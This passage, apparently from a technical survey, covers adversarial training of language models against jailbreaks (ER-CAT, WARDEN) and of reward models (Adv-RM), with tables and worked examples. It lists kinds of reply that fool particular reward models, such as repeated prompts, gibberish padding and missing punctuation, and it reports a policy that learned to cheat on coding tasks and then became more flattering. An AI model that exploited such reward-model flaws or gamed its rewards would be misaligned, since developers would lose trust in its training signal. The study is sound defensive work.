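|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

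ER-CAT is clearly better on Llama-2 but clearly worse on Llama-3.1. On Vicuna it is slightly less robust but much more useful. However, Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, and this change alone could explain the Vicuna result. Varying β between 0.2 and 1.0 produced no clear trend, and they report no run with the lower weight and no penalty. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the singular values matter in real models. The penalty increased training time by 9% to 36%.

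### A second maximum, over the training examples

The usual robust loss gives every harmful request the same weight, so a few requests that remain easy to attack barely affect the average. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, add a second adversary that chooses the weights. Their method, WARDEN, first runs the usual search on each request, which gives losses L₁, L₂ and so on. It then maximises the weighted average of these losses over all weightings whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal weights is at most r. A small penalty κ on the divergence keeps the calculation stable. The maximum equals

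min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λr + (λ + κ) ln( average of exp(L_i / (λ + κ)) ) ]

and the weight of each request is proportional to exp(L_i / (λ + κ)). Suppose three requests have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. With λ + κ = 5, their weights are 29%, 30% and 41%, which is close to equal. With λ + κ = 1, they are 12%, 16% and 72%, so the update mostly concerns the third request. Finding the best λ is a minimisation over a single number, which adds little to the cost of the embedding search.

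The next table shows the average success of four kinds of attack and the share of 40 simple, harmless requests that the model answered. WARDEN recomputed λ at every step for CAT and CAPO, and learned it gradually for MixAT.

| Model and base method | attack success: base | with WARDEN | harmless answered: base | with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 6.3 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
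| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

The largest improvement without a loss of usefulness was for CAPO on Mistral. On Zephyr, the same combination made the model refuse more than half of the simple harmless requests. Most of the other differences are small, and with 40 test requests, one request can change an attack's success rate by 2.5 points. For CAPO on Mistral, a reweighting limit of about r = 0.1 worked best, and larger limits let a few hard requests dominate.

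Usefulness looks much better in the tests by Zhang and colleagues than in those by Fu and Wang, where CAT cut Mistral's win rate from 91% to 16%. The two studies used different Mistral versions, training settings and measures of usefulness. Zhang and colleagues relied mostly on multiple-choice questions. Xhonneux and colleagues had warned that such tests usually leave out the formatting of a conversation, so a model that refuses most requests in conversation can still score well.

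WARDEN reweights only the requests and attacks already in training. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this gives no guarantee against a substantially different attack.

### Reward models

A reward model reads a request x and a reply y and computes a score, R(x, y), meant to predict how much people would like the reply. Its training data consist of pairs in which people preferred reply a to reply b, and the usual loss is

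ln(1 + exp(−(R(x, a) − R(x, b))))

This is the logistic loss, with the difference between the two scores as the margin. Developers then use the reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes high-scoring replies more likely. RLHF is itself a search for inputs that raise R. If R is too high for some bad replies, the language model may learn to write them, so the score rises while quality falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

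An attacker of a reward model may write any reply at all, so there is no small perturbation set in which the right answer stays fixed. The search needs some other sign that a reply is bad. In Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, a second reward model provides it. One round works as follows:

1. Train a language model, the search policy, to write replies that the target R₁ scores above a threshold T(x) and that the second model R₂ scores very low. T(x) is the average score of ordinary replies to x.
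2. Keep the replies that pass the threshold and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each with an ordinary reply of above-average score, and label the ordinary one as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

When a reply passes the threshold, the search policy receives a reward of R₁ − λR₂, with λ between 8 and 12. Suppose one reply scores 3.0 on R₁ and 2.5 on R₂, and another scores 0.5 and −2.0. With λ = 10, the first earns −22 and the second 20.5. The policy is therefore rewarded more for a reply that scores only slightly above average on R₁ but very low on R₂. In an ablation test without the threshold, the attack never succeeded, presumably because the policy could write replies that score low on both models.

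Human judges agreed that the attack had found a worse reply with a higher score in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Each figure is based on about 50 pairs. The Skywork model gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to text without punctuation.

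### Retraining in rounds

In PGD training, each update uses attacks on the current parameters, while Adv-RM completes a long search against a frozen reward model and then fully refits the model. This resembles the alternating best responses that can cycle forever even for a linear classifier. But Adv-RM keeps the pairs from earlier rounds, so a new reward model that returned to an old weakness would do badly on its own training data. That should make cycling less likely, though Bukharin and colleagues offer no proof.

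After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and they stopped. This result covers only the eight-billion-parameter reward models they trained themselves, since they attacked the three large models without retraining them. It also covers only one search procedure. A search with another policy or a different R₂ might still find bad replies with high scores. If both reward models overrate the same bad reply, the search isn't rewarded for producing it, and the filter would discard it anyway. The attack's failure, like that of a PGD attack on an image classifier, therefore doesn't show that no adversarial replies remain.

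RLHF is a more independent test, because it searches for high scores without using R₂. With Adv-RM reward models, the language model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. In a simulated setting, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, the best quality reached during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that reward hacking started later. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

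*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. The models trained with adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point, and another language model preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase this preference.

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a detector to recognise when a policy is exploiting it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains the detector on the reward model's internal values, alongside a policy that searches for ways to exploit the reward model. A policy trained to cheat on programming tasks also became more flattering, although it was not rewarded for flattery, and a detector trained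 in one area helped in others. Some weaknesses may therefore share a cause, which would help a defence work against attacks it was not trained on.

*HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each with a good reply and one that exploits the scoring, and finds severe failures in particular categories. The final score of such a model is a weighted sum w·z of internal features z with weights w, as in a linear classifier. Without further training, HARVE uses a small set of example pairs to estimate the directions in which exploiting replies shift z, and removes the part of w that lies along them. A shift d of any size in those directions then leaves the score unchanged, because w·d = 0. Shifts in any other direction affect the score as before, so the protection depends on how well the examples cover the ways of exploiting the score.
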